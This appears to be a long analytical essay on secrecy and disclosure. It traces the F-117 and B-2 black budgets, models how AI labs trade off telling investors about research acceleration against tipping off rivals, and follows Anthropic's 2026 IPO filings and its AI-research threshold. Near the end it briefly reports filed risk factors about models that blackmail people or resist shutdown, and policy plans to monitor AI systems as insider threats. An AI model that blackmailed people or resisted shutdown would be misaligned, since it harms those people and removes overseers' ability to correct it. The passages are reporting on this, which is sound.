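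The F-117's cost averaged a little under $600 million a year from the contract to the last deliveries. United States defense spending rose from about $134 billion in 1980 to about $300 billion in 1989, so the aircraft took up roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of it. The Manhattan Project had needed nearly 2% of the War Department's budget. The Pentagon's peacetime budget was so large by the 1980s that a program like the F-117 was easier to hide in it than the bomb had been in the wartime budget.

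Hiding the people was harder. Lockheed's workforce on the aircraft grew from about 75 to a few thousand, and each worker needed a security clearance that took months. Those still waiting worked in a shop called "the icebox," on parts that revealed nothing secret. Rich said the clearance problem "held us back." Once the planes were in service, about 3,500 people worked at or supported their remote base in Nevada. Many flew there each week on a chartered airliner and could not tell their families where they had been.

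### Leaks and crashes

*Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981), by the House Armed Services Committee's investigations subcommittee, says that for the first three years, from 1977, "very few, if any" members of Congress knew about the stealth program, along with a few staff. Even so, by June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of Armed Forces Journal, had written a fairly detailed article about it from unclassified sources. He held it back at the Pentagon's request.

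The growth of the budget made this level of secrecy difficult to maintain. Armed Forces Journal put stealth funding in early 1977 at about $10 million a year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980), Perry said that by 1980 it was 100 times its 1977 level, which would make it about $1 billion a year for all stealth work, including a planned bomber. That spring he extended access to more than 100 members and officials of Congress. He later testified that he had needed to brief more and more people in the Pentagon, in Congress and at the contractors, and that he had already concluded he could not hide the program's existence much longer.

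Newspaper stories appeared in June and August. On 20 August Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and told members that absolute secrecy was essential. That evening ABC News showed drawings of the aircraft. One member complained that viewers had received "clearer information" than the committee. Two days later Defense Secretary Harold Brown confirmed that the United States had stealth technology.

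Brown and Perry said they were limiting the damage from the leaks. By admitting that the technology existed, they hoped to stop reporters from digging for technical details that would help Soviet air defenses. Others suspected that the White House wanted to look strong on defense before the 1980 election, because President Jimmy Carter had canceled another bomber, the B-1. Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that sources in the Pentagon and White House had told him Carter decided to leak the information himself. Carter denied it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure* reported that the subcommittee sided with the critics and called the announcement "a serious mistake." Carter's own party controlled the House, so the finding was not simply a partisan attack. But Perry's explanation is also plausible. A program that had grown a hundredfold was going to leak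 sooner or later, and an administration seeking re-election may not have minded the disclosure.

Either way, officials still hid how quickly they were turning stealth technology into weapons, which was more useful to keep secret than the technology's existence. The public knew that stealth worked, but not that Lockheed was already building an attack aircraft with it. *The Invisible Airplane Issue* reported that most experts on Capitol Hill did not expect a strategic stealth aircraft to enter service before the mid-1990s. That was roughly right for the bomber, but the F-117 flew within a year and was in service three years later.

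Estimates of how many legislators knew about the programs in the 1980s vary. Collier (2026), in *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth*, says only eight did, while *The dark secret of black budget* says about 50 members knew "bits and pieces" of the black budget and only a handful had broad access to it. Neither number fits well with the 100 or more people Perry had briefed. Most likely, many legislators had heard of the technology but few could see the budgets and aircraft.

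The Air Force could control who was briefed on the F-117 more easily than it could hide crashes. Lockheed lost one F-117 before delivery, and two Air Force pilots died in crashes in July 1986 and October 1987. The 1986 crash was in a national forest in California. The Air Force closed off the area and refused to say what kind of plane it was, which encouraged reporters to think it was the stealth fighter. *The Black Jet* attributes both fatal crashes mainly to spatial disorientation, meaning that the pilots lost track of which way was up. Secrecy may have contributed, because it required crews to fly after dark. After the government acknowledged the aircraft, the wing's commander said that training was much easier when pilots could see outside.

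The Pentagon acknowledged the F-117 in November 1988. By October 1989, according to Maroni, any member of Congress could ask to see the program's data. On 21 April 1990, two F-117s landed in front of a crowd at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, and the pilots' families saw the planes for the first time.

### The stealth bomber's price

The B-2 stealth bomber was too expensive to hide the way the F-117 had been hidden. The House Armed Services Committee calculated that black funding had risen eightfold between 1981 and 1986, and its chairman, Les Aspin, said that the bomber and a cruise missile accounted for much of it. Outside estimates for all black programs were $5.5 billion in 1981 and $24 billion to $35 billion in the 1990 budget request, although Maroni warns that these figures include some intelligence spending.

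Almost everyone knew the bomber existed, but most legislators who voted for it could not find out what it cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Lifting the Veil* said that members of Congress had no way to tell whether the plane would be on time or worth its price, though it said there was no reason to think that the builder, Northrop, was managing the program badly. Senator John Glenn warned Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that hiding the cost was "eroding congressional support for the program," according to Collier. In 1986 Aspin and the committee's senior Republican, Bill Dickinson, argued that the Pentagon could declassify 70% of special access funding without harming national security.

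In December 1988, the Air Force published an estimate of $516 million per bomber, and six months later it raised the estimate to $532 million. At that time it planned to buy 132 aircraft for about $70 billion. According to Collier, the government eventually bought 20 for $44.7 billion, or over $2 billion each.

Most of this fourfold increase came from the smaller order, not from waste hidden by secrecy. Designing the bomber and building its factories cost about the same for 20 planes as for 132, so each plane had to carry a larger share. Secrecy did harm mainly by delaying debate. By the time Congress as a whole could debate the price, the government had already spent more than $20 billion, which canceling the program would not recover. Members could still cut the order, and they did so as the Cold War ended. If they had seen the price in the early 1980s, they might have chosen a different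 aircraft.

Congress changed the rules in December 1987 with a law that created what is now section 119 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which governs special access programs. The law required the Pentagon to send the defense committees an annual report with the total budget request for these programs and a description, milestones, past costs and expected future costs for each one. The Pentagon also had to justify each new program. Under an amendment that took effect in 1991, it cannot start a new program until 30 days after it has notified the committees.

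The Secretary of Defense can waive the reporting rules for a particular program if reporting some of the information would harm national security. The Secretary must then give that information to the chairman and senior minority member of each defense committee, including the two defense appropriations subcommittees. Officials call these "waived" programs. At most 12 legislators learn the details, compared with the seven whom Stimson and Bush briefed on the atomic bomb in 1944.

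The statute is also weaker now because, according to a note in the Code, the duty to submit the annual reports ended on 31 December 2021. The 30-day notice requirement for new programs has no such end date.

### Whether secrecy hid waste

The clearest case of secrecy hiding money from overseers involves the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which builds and runs American spy satellites. The government did not admit the agency existed until 1992 and kept its funding unlabeled within the defense budget. Satellites take years to build, so the NRO collected money well before it needed to spend it. In 1995 and 1996 officials discovered that it had built up an unspent reserve, estimated at first at more than $1 billion and later at close to $4 billion. The Director of Central Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense, who were supposed to supervise the agency, had not known how large the reserve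 was. In February 1996 they removed the NRO's director and his deputy.

There was no sign that anyone had stolen the money. But Congress had kept appropriating more for an agency that already had billions to spare, because so few people could compare what it asked for with what it had left. With an ordinary agency, any legislator, auditor or journalist could have made that comparison from public documents.

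Pentagon inspectors found a similar weakness among the contractors. In 1987 the Defense Investigative Service reviewed 101 special access programs at 607 contractor sites. According to the House Armed Services Committee's account, which Maroni cites, the review found that a quarter of the contractors' special access operations had never been inspected and another quarter had been inspected only once. It also found a "significant number" of programs that were illegitimate or unknown to the people meant to police them. A Pentagon official called this last finding "completely wrong." A review panel then recommended 42 changes, and the Secretary of Defense approved 40 of them.

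The F-117 is a more mixed case. When the Pentagon acknowledged it, officers presented it as a model of what a program could do with less oversight. The Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53% and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed. A final development cost of nearly $2 billion would imply an original estimate of about $1.3 billion. Many openly funded weapons have overrun by as much, so the increase does not show that secrecy made the F-117 more expensive. However, officials could praise the program for years before anyone outside could check their claims.

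Oversight by a small circle also has merits. Some congressional staff told Maroni that they examined black programs more carefully than their ordinary ones, and Aspin, who pushed for more disclosure, said oversight had "worked reasonably well." But a small circle depends heavily on its members' honesty. Representative Randy Cunningham, who sat on the House defense appropriations subcommittee, pleaded guilty to corruption charges in 2005. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *$28 Billion "Black Budget" Veils Pentagon Contracting* (2005) says he had gained at least $2.4 million in favors from defense contractors, and cites a report that the secrecy of the black budget made this possible.

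The Pentagon's best argument for hiding costs was that budget figures can be useful to a rival's intelligence services. A rival that saw a sudden rise in spending on lasers or sonar, for example, could direct its spies there. General Skantze of the Air Force made a similar argument about the stealth bomber in Air & Space Forces Magazine, saying that even the dollar values should stay classified. Maroni thinks the argument may hold for programs whose existence the government denies, but is less convincing for a bomber that everyone already knew about. This seems right, because until 1988 a published price for the F-117 would have revealed that the aircraft existed, whereas a price for the B-2 would mostly have helped Congress decide whether to buy it. Rich, who had benefited from this secrecy as much as anyone, wrote in his memoirs that it should not be used "to cover up mistakes or to block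 oversight by outside agencies."

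## Why raising private capital requires showing what a lab can do

Ben Rich needed private money for stealth only once, and he got it from Lockheed's directors. An AI lab has to persuade investors every time it raises money, and those who aren't persuaded can buy shares in a rival.

Investors know less about a lab than its managers do. If they cannot tell a strong lab from a weak one, they will offer a price that suits an average lab, and the strong lab will sell its shares for less than they are worth. The strong lab can try to avoid this by explaining how good it is, but *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1980) points out that a company often cannot tell potential investors about its prospects without also telling potential competitors.

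### What silence costs the owners

Suppose a lab will be worth $1 trillion once it has raised $50 billion. Its managers know this because they have watched an internal model speed up their research. Investors have not seen the model and think the lab will be worth only $200 billion after the investment, so they want a quarter of the shares for their $50 billion. The existing owners keep the other three quarters, which are actually worth $750 billion.

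If the lab reveals its progress and investors believe it, $50 billion buys only 5% of the shares. But rivals may learn something too, and the lab will be worth less if they catch up. Call this loss L, in billions of dollars. The owners now keep 95% of what is left, so disclosure pays if

0.95 × (1,000 − L) > 750,

which means that L must be below about $210 billion. This assumes investors forget about L when they set the price. If they remember it, the lab has to sell slightly more than 5%, and the limit falls to $200 billion.

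Keeping quiet costs the owners that $200 billion, because they hand over shares worth $250 billion for $50 billion in cash. More generally, if a lab is worth *V* but investors believe it is worth only *U*, raising an amount *I* costs its owners *I* × (*V*/*U* − 1). The pressure to disclose therefore grows with the sum the lab needs and with how much investors undervalue it, and a lab that needs no new money doesn't face this cost.

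### Giving part of the secret away

The full version of *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) models companies that compete to make a discovery. Each has private knowledge that affects how likely it is to succeed and how soon. It wants investors to know how much it knows, but it can only show them through signals that also help its competitors.

The result is partial disclosure. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) describes how a company that publishes some of its valuable knowledge can then sell shares on better terms, but its expected profits fall because competitors are more likely to succeed. Investors judge how much the company is keeping secret by how much it is willing to publish.

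One reason a weak company might not imitate a strong one by publishing just as much is that it can lose more by doing so. Suppose that in a hypothetical race, each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its research speed, and its value is proportional to its chance of winning. A lab four times as fast as its only rival wins 80% of the time. If it publishes something that doubles the rival's speed, it wins 67% of the time, so it loses a sixth of its value. A lab only as fast as its rival would fall from 50% to 33%, losing a third of its value. In the earlier example, disclosure let the owners keep 95% of the shares instead of 75%. That makes up for losing a sixth of the company's value but not a third, so only the strong lab publishes.

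Research acceleration doesn't fit this model well. Investors should believe a lab that publishes a training method because the disclosure gives rivals something they can use. Announcing only that research has doubled in speed helps rivals much less, but a weak lab could easily make the same announcement, so investors have less reason to believe it. To convince them, the lab would have to show evidence, and good evidence of why its research is faster is likely to reveal something about its methods.

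### What investors can infer from silence

Investors might assume the worst of any company that stays quiet. If disclosure is free, this forces every company to disclose. The best company discloses so that investors don't price it as average. That lowers the average value of the companies still silent, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

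Real companies withhold a lot of information, and in 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia offered an explanation. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) sets it out step by step. In his model, a manager gets imperfect information about what a company is worth and can publish it or withhold it, but cannot lie. Publishing lowers the company's value by a fixed amount, for example because competitors use the information. The manager wants the highest possible share price. Investors understand all this and set the price based on what they expect the company to be worth, with an allowance for risk.

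Verrecchia proved that whenever publishing has a cost, there is exactly one threshold, and the manager publishes only news better than it. A higher cost raises the threshold. When the cost is zero, the manager always publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

In a simplified version, suppose a lab is equally likely to be worth anything from nothing to $1,000 billion, and its manager knows the exact figure. If publishing costs $100 billion, the threshold for publishing is $200 billion, because a lab worth that much would be worth $100 billion after publishing, the same as the average lab that doesn't publish. If publishing costs $400 billion, the threshold rises to $800 billion. A lab worth $700 billion, well above the average, would then stay silent, because investors would value it at $400 billion if it didn't publish and only $300 billion if it did.

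So investors cannot conclude from a lab's silence that it has nothing to show. The lab may have good news that isn't good enough to justify letting rivals see it.

Richardson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, cites a later result of Verrecchia's that the disclosure threshold falls as information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information does a company more harm. This suggests that labs will publish revenue more readily than research speed, since accountants can measure revenue to within a few percent, while METR could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only within a wide range.

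The assumption that fits AI labs least well is that publishing costs the same whatever the news. Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) drop this assumption in *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* and study a case in which disclosure costs more when investors know less. That seems more realistic for AI labs, since a lab that has learned how to double its research speed has more worth copying than one that has not.

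If the loss from publishing rises steeply enough with a lab's value, the 1983 result could even reverse, with the labs furthest ahead staying silent. Suppose investors value silent labs at $400 billion. A lab worth $600 billion that would lose $100 billion by publishing should publish, because it ends up with $500 billion. A lab worth $900 billion that would lose $600 billion should stay silent, because publishing would leave it with only $300 billion.

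### Telling a few people in confidence

When a company informs investors publicly, it also informs its rivals. A lab that raises money privately can often avoid this by telling only potential investors.

Yosha (1995), in *Information Disclosure Costs and the Choice of Financing Source*, modeled a company that can raise money from one financier or from many. Whatever it discloses might leak to competitors. Dealing with one financier limits this risk but costs more. Higher-quality companies have more to lose from a leak, so they choose the single financier despite the extra cost. This implies that rivals can learn something from the choice, because a company that chooses expensive private money may have something to protect.

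Suppose the invented lab would lose $300 billion if its rivals learned everything, while silence would cost its owners $200 billion. It should not publish, but it may still gain by telling investors in confidence. If each investor has a one in ten chance of leaking the secret, independently of the others, telling one investor has an expected loss of $30 billion. With ten investors, the chance of at least one leak is 65% and the expected loss is $195 billion, slightly less than the cost of silence. With eleven, the expected loss is $206 billion, and the lab should say nothing. One in ten is not especially pessimistic, since one of the seven members of Congress briefed on the atomic bomb was caught talking to a reporter.

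Yosha was writing about small and medium-size companies, which one bank or investor can fund. A frontier lab needs so much money that it usually has to go to several investors, which makes leaks more likely. Few investors could fund a whole round alone. Even SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, was reportedly selling bonds to raise about $11 billion for its next payment to the lab (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*).

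Confidentiality also helps less when the investor is a competitor. Anton and Yao start from a dilemma the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot judge an idea until they have seen it, and by then they may have little reason to pay for it. In Anton and Yao's model, a seller with no legal protection faces two competing buyers who can use anything it shows them. The seller can still get paid by revealing part of the idea and agreeing to lose some of its own wealth if the rest proves worthless. The less wealth it can put at risk, the more of the idea it has to reveal, and the less it earns.

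Anthropic has a version of this problem with Amazon, an investor that also builds AI models. A confidentiality agreement can forbid an investor from using what it learns, but the investor's engineers will probably still remember that a particular approach works.

### What investors receive and what the law requires

A private company in the United States can raise an unlimited amount of money without publishing a prospectus, the detailed document required for a public share offering. The basic exemption covers sales that do not involve the public. According to the SEC's *Private Placements* (2024), buyers must be able to judge the investment or bear the risk, have access to the kind of information a prospectus would contain, and agree not to resell the shares to the public. The limits are vague, and qualifying gets harder as the number of buyers grows and their connection to the company's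 management weakens.

Most companies therefore use a more specific rule, Rule 506. Its usual version, Rule 506(b), bars a company from advertising the sale but lets it sell to any number of accredited investors. An individual is accredited with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home, and large investment firms generally qualify too. The company may also sell to up to 35 other buyers, but must then give them financial statements and other required documents. The SEC's *Private Placements under Regulation D* explains that a company selling only to accredited investors can choose what to tell them. The company's only required filing is a short form, due within 15 days of the first sale, briefly describing the company, its managers and the offering.

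The company still may not commit fraud. It must not make false statements about material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, or leave out material facts if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A lab whose research speed has doubled could probably give investors its revenue and say nothing about research. But it would be taking a serious legal risk if it told them that its research was going at the usual pace, or gave them an old estimate as though it were current.

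Investors usually want more information than the law guarantees them, and they can refuse to invest until they get it. The SEC advises them to treat a company's failure to answer their questions as a warning. In a large round, they typically sign a confidentiality agreement and then see the company's accounts, contracts and internal forecasts. In mid-2026, for example, Anthropic gave its investors forecasts of revenue and operating profit. Many companies also write an offering memorandum, which resembles a prospectus but is private and not usually reviewed by regulators.

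A lab can also demonstrate an unreleased model. Anton and Yao mention two common ways of showing something without revealing everything: displaying a prototype that buyers may not take apart, and leaving important details out of a pitch to a venture capitalist. An AI lab can do both at once by letting investors question a model without telling them how it was trained. Such evidence matters most to labs that raise money before they have a product, because they have no sales to show.

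To learn the rate of progress, however, investors would need to see several generations of internal models with their dates, or measurements of how quickly the lab's researchers work. They can get a hint from a forecast, since a lab that expects its models to improve unusually fast must have some reason. But they could accept the forecast and buy shares without learning that the reason was AI doing the research.

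### Exaggeration

Investors cannot easily check what a lab tells them about its research, so a lab that needs to impress them may exaggerate instead of informing them. The incentive to exaggerate is large. Suppose a lab is really worth $200 billion after raising $50 billion, but persuades investors that it is worth $1,000 billion. It sells them a 5% stake instead of 25%, and the existing owners' shares are worth $190 billion instead of $150 billion. The investors have paid $50 billion for shares worth $10 billion.

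This does happen in private sales. The SEC charged a broker, Advanced Equities, over its pitch for shares in an alternative energy company. It alleged that the broker told investors the company had more than $2 billion in orders waiting, when the figure had never exceeded $42 million. Investors can check a company's orders much more easily than a lab's research speed.

Verrecchia's 1983 model cannot address this objection because it assumes the manager cannot lie. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) summarizes a more recent model in which regulators may do best to leave disclosure voluntary if investors can believe what companies choose to tell them. Otherwise, regulators have to choose between encouraging companies to innovate and helping them learn from one another.

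Labs have some ways to make their claims credible. They can let an investor's own engineers test a model, or invite an outside evaluator to examine their data. Founders who keep most of their wealth in the company's shares will lose money along with everyone else if the claims are false, which is the kind of stake that Anton and Yao's model requires. Labs also return to investors repeatedly, sometimes within months, and a lab that missed its last forecasts will have trouble convincing investors of the next ones. Stimson and Marshall were in a similar position with Congress.

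These checks work better for revenue than for research acceleration. Investors find out within a quarter or two whether a sales forecast was right. If a lab says AI has doubled its research speed and the next model disappoints, the managers can blame a failed training run or a chip shortage, and they may be telling the truth. The objection therefore weakens the case that investors learn a lab's true rate of progress, though they will probably hear a good deal about it.

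Exaggeration may also help hide a real acceleration. If every lab tells investors that AI is transforming its research, a lab where this is true needs better proof to get a higher valuation. It may decide that the proof would help rivals too much and accept an ordinary valuation instead.

### The rounds of 2026

How much a lab would lose by doing that depends on how large a stake it has to sell. In March 2026, Dina reports, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Two months later Anthropic raised $65 billion in a round that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding*, valued the company at $965 billion. Both valuations include the new money.

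In September, OpenAI went back to investors for at least $30 billion after postponing its public offering, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). It appears to have settled for less, because by November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

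The last column of the table applies the formula from the invented example to each lab. It shows the share of the lab's true value that its existing owners would have lost by keeping quiet if the lab had secretly been worth twice what investors thought.

| Round | Raised | Valuation | Share sold | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | 7.2% |
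| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI, November | $11 billion | $1,250 billion | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The invented lab lost 20% of its value by keeping quiet, because it sold a quarter of its shares at a fifth of their worth. The real labs were valued so highly that they could raise enormous sums by selling small stakes. In March OpenAI would have had a fairly strong reason to tell investors about a hidden acceleration, since silence would have cost its owners $122 billion. In November silence would have cost them $11 billion, and they might well have accepted that loss to keep rivals from finding out.

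This calculation ignores the possibility that investors refuse to invest at all. A lab that cannot raise money at any price has to disclose more or cut its spending, however small a stake it hoped to sell. But there is little sign that either lab was close to that point in 2026. One person who described OpenAI's talks to reporters said that investors were leading the demand, though anyone selling shares would have a reason to say this.

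OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company." The day before, OpenAI had announced that it was canceling the launch of a model that had failed its internal safety tests. Yosha's model predicts that a company with secrets to protect will stay private, although Altman did not mention secrecy.

Anthropic did go public in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported. Even then, it sold some shares privately alongside the public offering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) says that the company sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. That comes to about $93.5 billion, which leaves about $26 billion for the private sale. (The public total is higher than the $81 billion first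 reported, probably because the banks handling the offering used an option to buy extra shares.)

Investors had learned a great deal about both labs through private fundraising by June, when Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* remarked that Wall Street already knew "both of these stories very well." Neither lab had yet published a prospectus, and the public knew much less. When Anthropic announced its May round, it gave the sum, the valuation, the lead investors and annualized revenue of $47 billion, but none of these figures described the speed of its research. Outsiders could test Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released the same day, but not the models it was still using internally.

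The terms of private rounds do leak. Reporters knew the valuation OpenAI was seeking before the company had signed a term sheet (the outline of a deal) with any investor. In principle, a valuation could reveal a hidden acceleration in research, because investors who had seen evidence of one would pay more. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was also approaching $70 billion by the autumn. When its valuation rose from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion in eight months, outsiders could not tell whether investors had seen evidence of faster research or were only responding to sales growth.

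## What a public share offering puts on record

When a lab raises money privately, outsiders have to guess from leaked valuations what its investors know. A lab that sells shares to the public has to publish an account of its business, and people who buy the shares can sue if that account misleads them. Anthropic went through this process between June and November 2026. By the end, it had told the public that its research was speeding up enough to meet a threshold in its own safety policy, but it didn't say by how much.

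### From the draft to the sale

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. It gave neither the number of shares nor the price, because a company that announces an offering this early may publish only a few basic facts. The SEC's staff read the draft and send comments, and the company can revise it or drop the offering before its rivals see the draft.

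A company that goes ahead with the offering loses this confidentiality. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the company must publish the registration statement and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it pitches the shares to large investors. Anthropic published its statement on 26 October, 21 weeks after announcing the draft, so its road show could start no earlier than 10 November.

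The statement has to include audited accounts, a description of the business, the company's most important contracts and a discussion of trends that could affect its results. It also has to list risk factors, the main reasons the shares might be a bad investment. Lawyers tend to make these lists long, since investors who have been warned about a problem will find it harder to sue over it. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's summary of Anthropic's list, which includes models that blackmail people or resist being shut down. Mowshowitz, who read the document closely, thought the company had still played the danger down a good deal.

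The SEC does not vouch for these disclosures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus." Another standard paragraph on the cover delays the statement's effective date, which would otherwise come automatically 20 days after filing. The company cannot sell shares before that date and can keep amending the text until then.

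The October version gave accounts only up to 30 June. Mowshowitz reported that some people accused Anthropic of hiding its third quarter, but thought 26 days was too short to prepare the figures. Anthropic would have had to add them before the sale began, because the SEC does not let a first public offering go ahead on accounts that are 135 or more days old. The June accounts would have been 141 days old by then.

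Anthropic added the missing third-quarter results a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, while an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic also disclosed its total spending commitments, which it had left blank in October.

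Outsiders could use these figures to check earlier reports. Anthropic had reportedly told its private investors to expect a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, and it did much better than that. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cited a press figure of $4.8 billion for first-quarter revenue. The filings imply $4.73 billion, so the offering mostly confirmed what had already leaked about revenue.

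The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November. According to Anthropic (2026), trading began the next day and the company completed the offering on 20 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called the offering a record. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion raised from the public, and existing shareholders who sold some of their shares received the rest.

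Seven companies bought shares in the private sale alongside the offering, at the same price per share. They were the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Nvidia and TSMC, along with Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models.

### Which secrets the law punishes

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy shares in a public offering sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood when it took effect, or if it left out a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, whereas investors in a private sale usually have to show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot.

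If Anthropic's shares fell from $83 to $50 because the public learned something the company should have put in its registration statement, buyers could claim up to $33 a share under section 11. Their claims could total about $37 billion if all of them still held their shares. The seven companies that bought privately could not use section 11, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that it covers only registered shares.

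But section 11 compensates people who paid too much, and a hidden acceleration could easily mean they paid too little. If a lab had secretly doubled its research speed and its shares rose when the news came out, the buyers would have made money and have nothing to claim. Those who had sold would have lost out. In Anthropic's offering, existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of shares.

Sellers have to rely on the general rule against securities fraud. In the best-known case, *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company falsely denied that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger became public sued. The Supreme Court held that whether the talks were material depended on how likely the merger was and how much it would matter to the company. It also said that silence is not misleading if the company has no duty to disclose. As in a private sale, then, denying an acceleration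 is much riskier than not mentioning it.

An acceleration can also be bad news for buyers. It could lead governments to restrict the company, or produce systems that its staff cannot control. If the shares then fell, buyers could complain that the company had known about the acceleration and hadn't disclosed it. This gives a lab's lawyers a reason to mention it among the risk factors, as Anthropic did. But the warning doesn't need to include a number, and a vague one may protect the company almost as well as a specific one.

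The public may learn less than private investors do about a company's financial forecasts. Federal law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if they include suitable warnings, but this protection does not cover a company's first public offering. Companies therefore usually publish a prospectus without the kind of financial forecasts that Anthropic had given its private investors.

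### What a company can keep to itself

The form does not require a lab to disclose trade secrets, such as how it trains its models or where it gets its data. A company has to file its most important contracts, but it can black out terms that are not material and that it treats as confidential. It must mark the gaps, and the SEC can ask to see the full text. A lab might be able to hide what it pays for each chip, but it could hardly hide the size of a contract like Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, which Rijo reports rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the first two versions of the filing.

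The form does not require a lab to disclose its research speed either. The closest requirements are to describe new products under development, if they matter to the business, and known trends that are reasonably likely to affect results. A lab that had doubled its research speed would have trouble arguing that this was immaterial. But it could probably satisfy both requirements by writing that AI was making its research faster, without publishing any measurements.

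### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the company's own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. One of its thresholds concerns AI that does AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting that threshold.

A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole can also meet it by doubling its pace, making two years of progress in one. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without much help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

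This is a stricter test than doubling each researcher's output. If researchers write code twice as fast but still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, progress will not fully double. But the test is also looser than it looks, because Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, not observe it.

### How the warning changed

Anthropic rewrote its warning about acceleration twice in 15 days. The table is based on the wording that Zinner and Rijo quote from the filings.

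| Filed | On noticing an acceleration | On the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Anthropic "may not identify" one until afterwards | No warning that the company was close to it |
| 2 November | Anthropic had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | Same as 2 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

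The middle column shows that in October Anthropic described a problem as something that might happen, and a week later admitted that it had already happened. Its lawyers had good reason to be careful about this difference, because in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for warning that security problems could arise when it allegedly already knew of one. The SEC's staff may also have asked for the change. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters no earlier than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, so the public will have to wait until at least mid-December to find out.

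A company cannot tell investors that its research has sped up if it hasn't noticed. Anthropic wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators," such as test scores for finished models. Those scores improve only after the research has sped up, so even an entirely honest lab would tell its investors late.

The last column changed faster than the research itself plausibly could have. Anthropic went from giving no warning to declaring the threshold met in about two weeks, and it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Its staff had most likely been weighing the evidence for some time and had to settle on a wording before the sale. Liability under Section 11 depends on whether a registration statement is accurate on the day it takes effect, so a statement that was accurate in October had to be accurate on 18 November too.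 On 5 November, between the two amendments, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reported METR's outside estimate of the company's acceleration.

The day before the second amendment, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In it, the company wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. As Zinner points out, the card does not contradict the amendment, because the card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company expects its research to go. But anyone who read only the card would probably have thought Anthropic was still short of the threshold.

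Zinner looked for a separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. The company had promised in the system card to publish more soon about its overall acceleration. Until it did, the public's main source on an important safety decision was a risk factor in a document written for investors.

The announcement could be advertising, since Mowshowitz reads self-improving AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. The legal risk makes an outright invention unlikely, but this kind of statement would be hard to prove false in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. To win, an investor would probably have to show that Anthropic did not really expect the doubling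 or left out strong evidence against it.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy also calls for recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. In the second amendment, the company wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### How much code Claude writes

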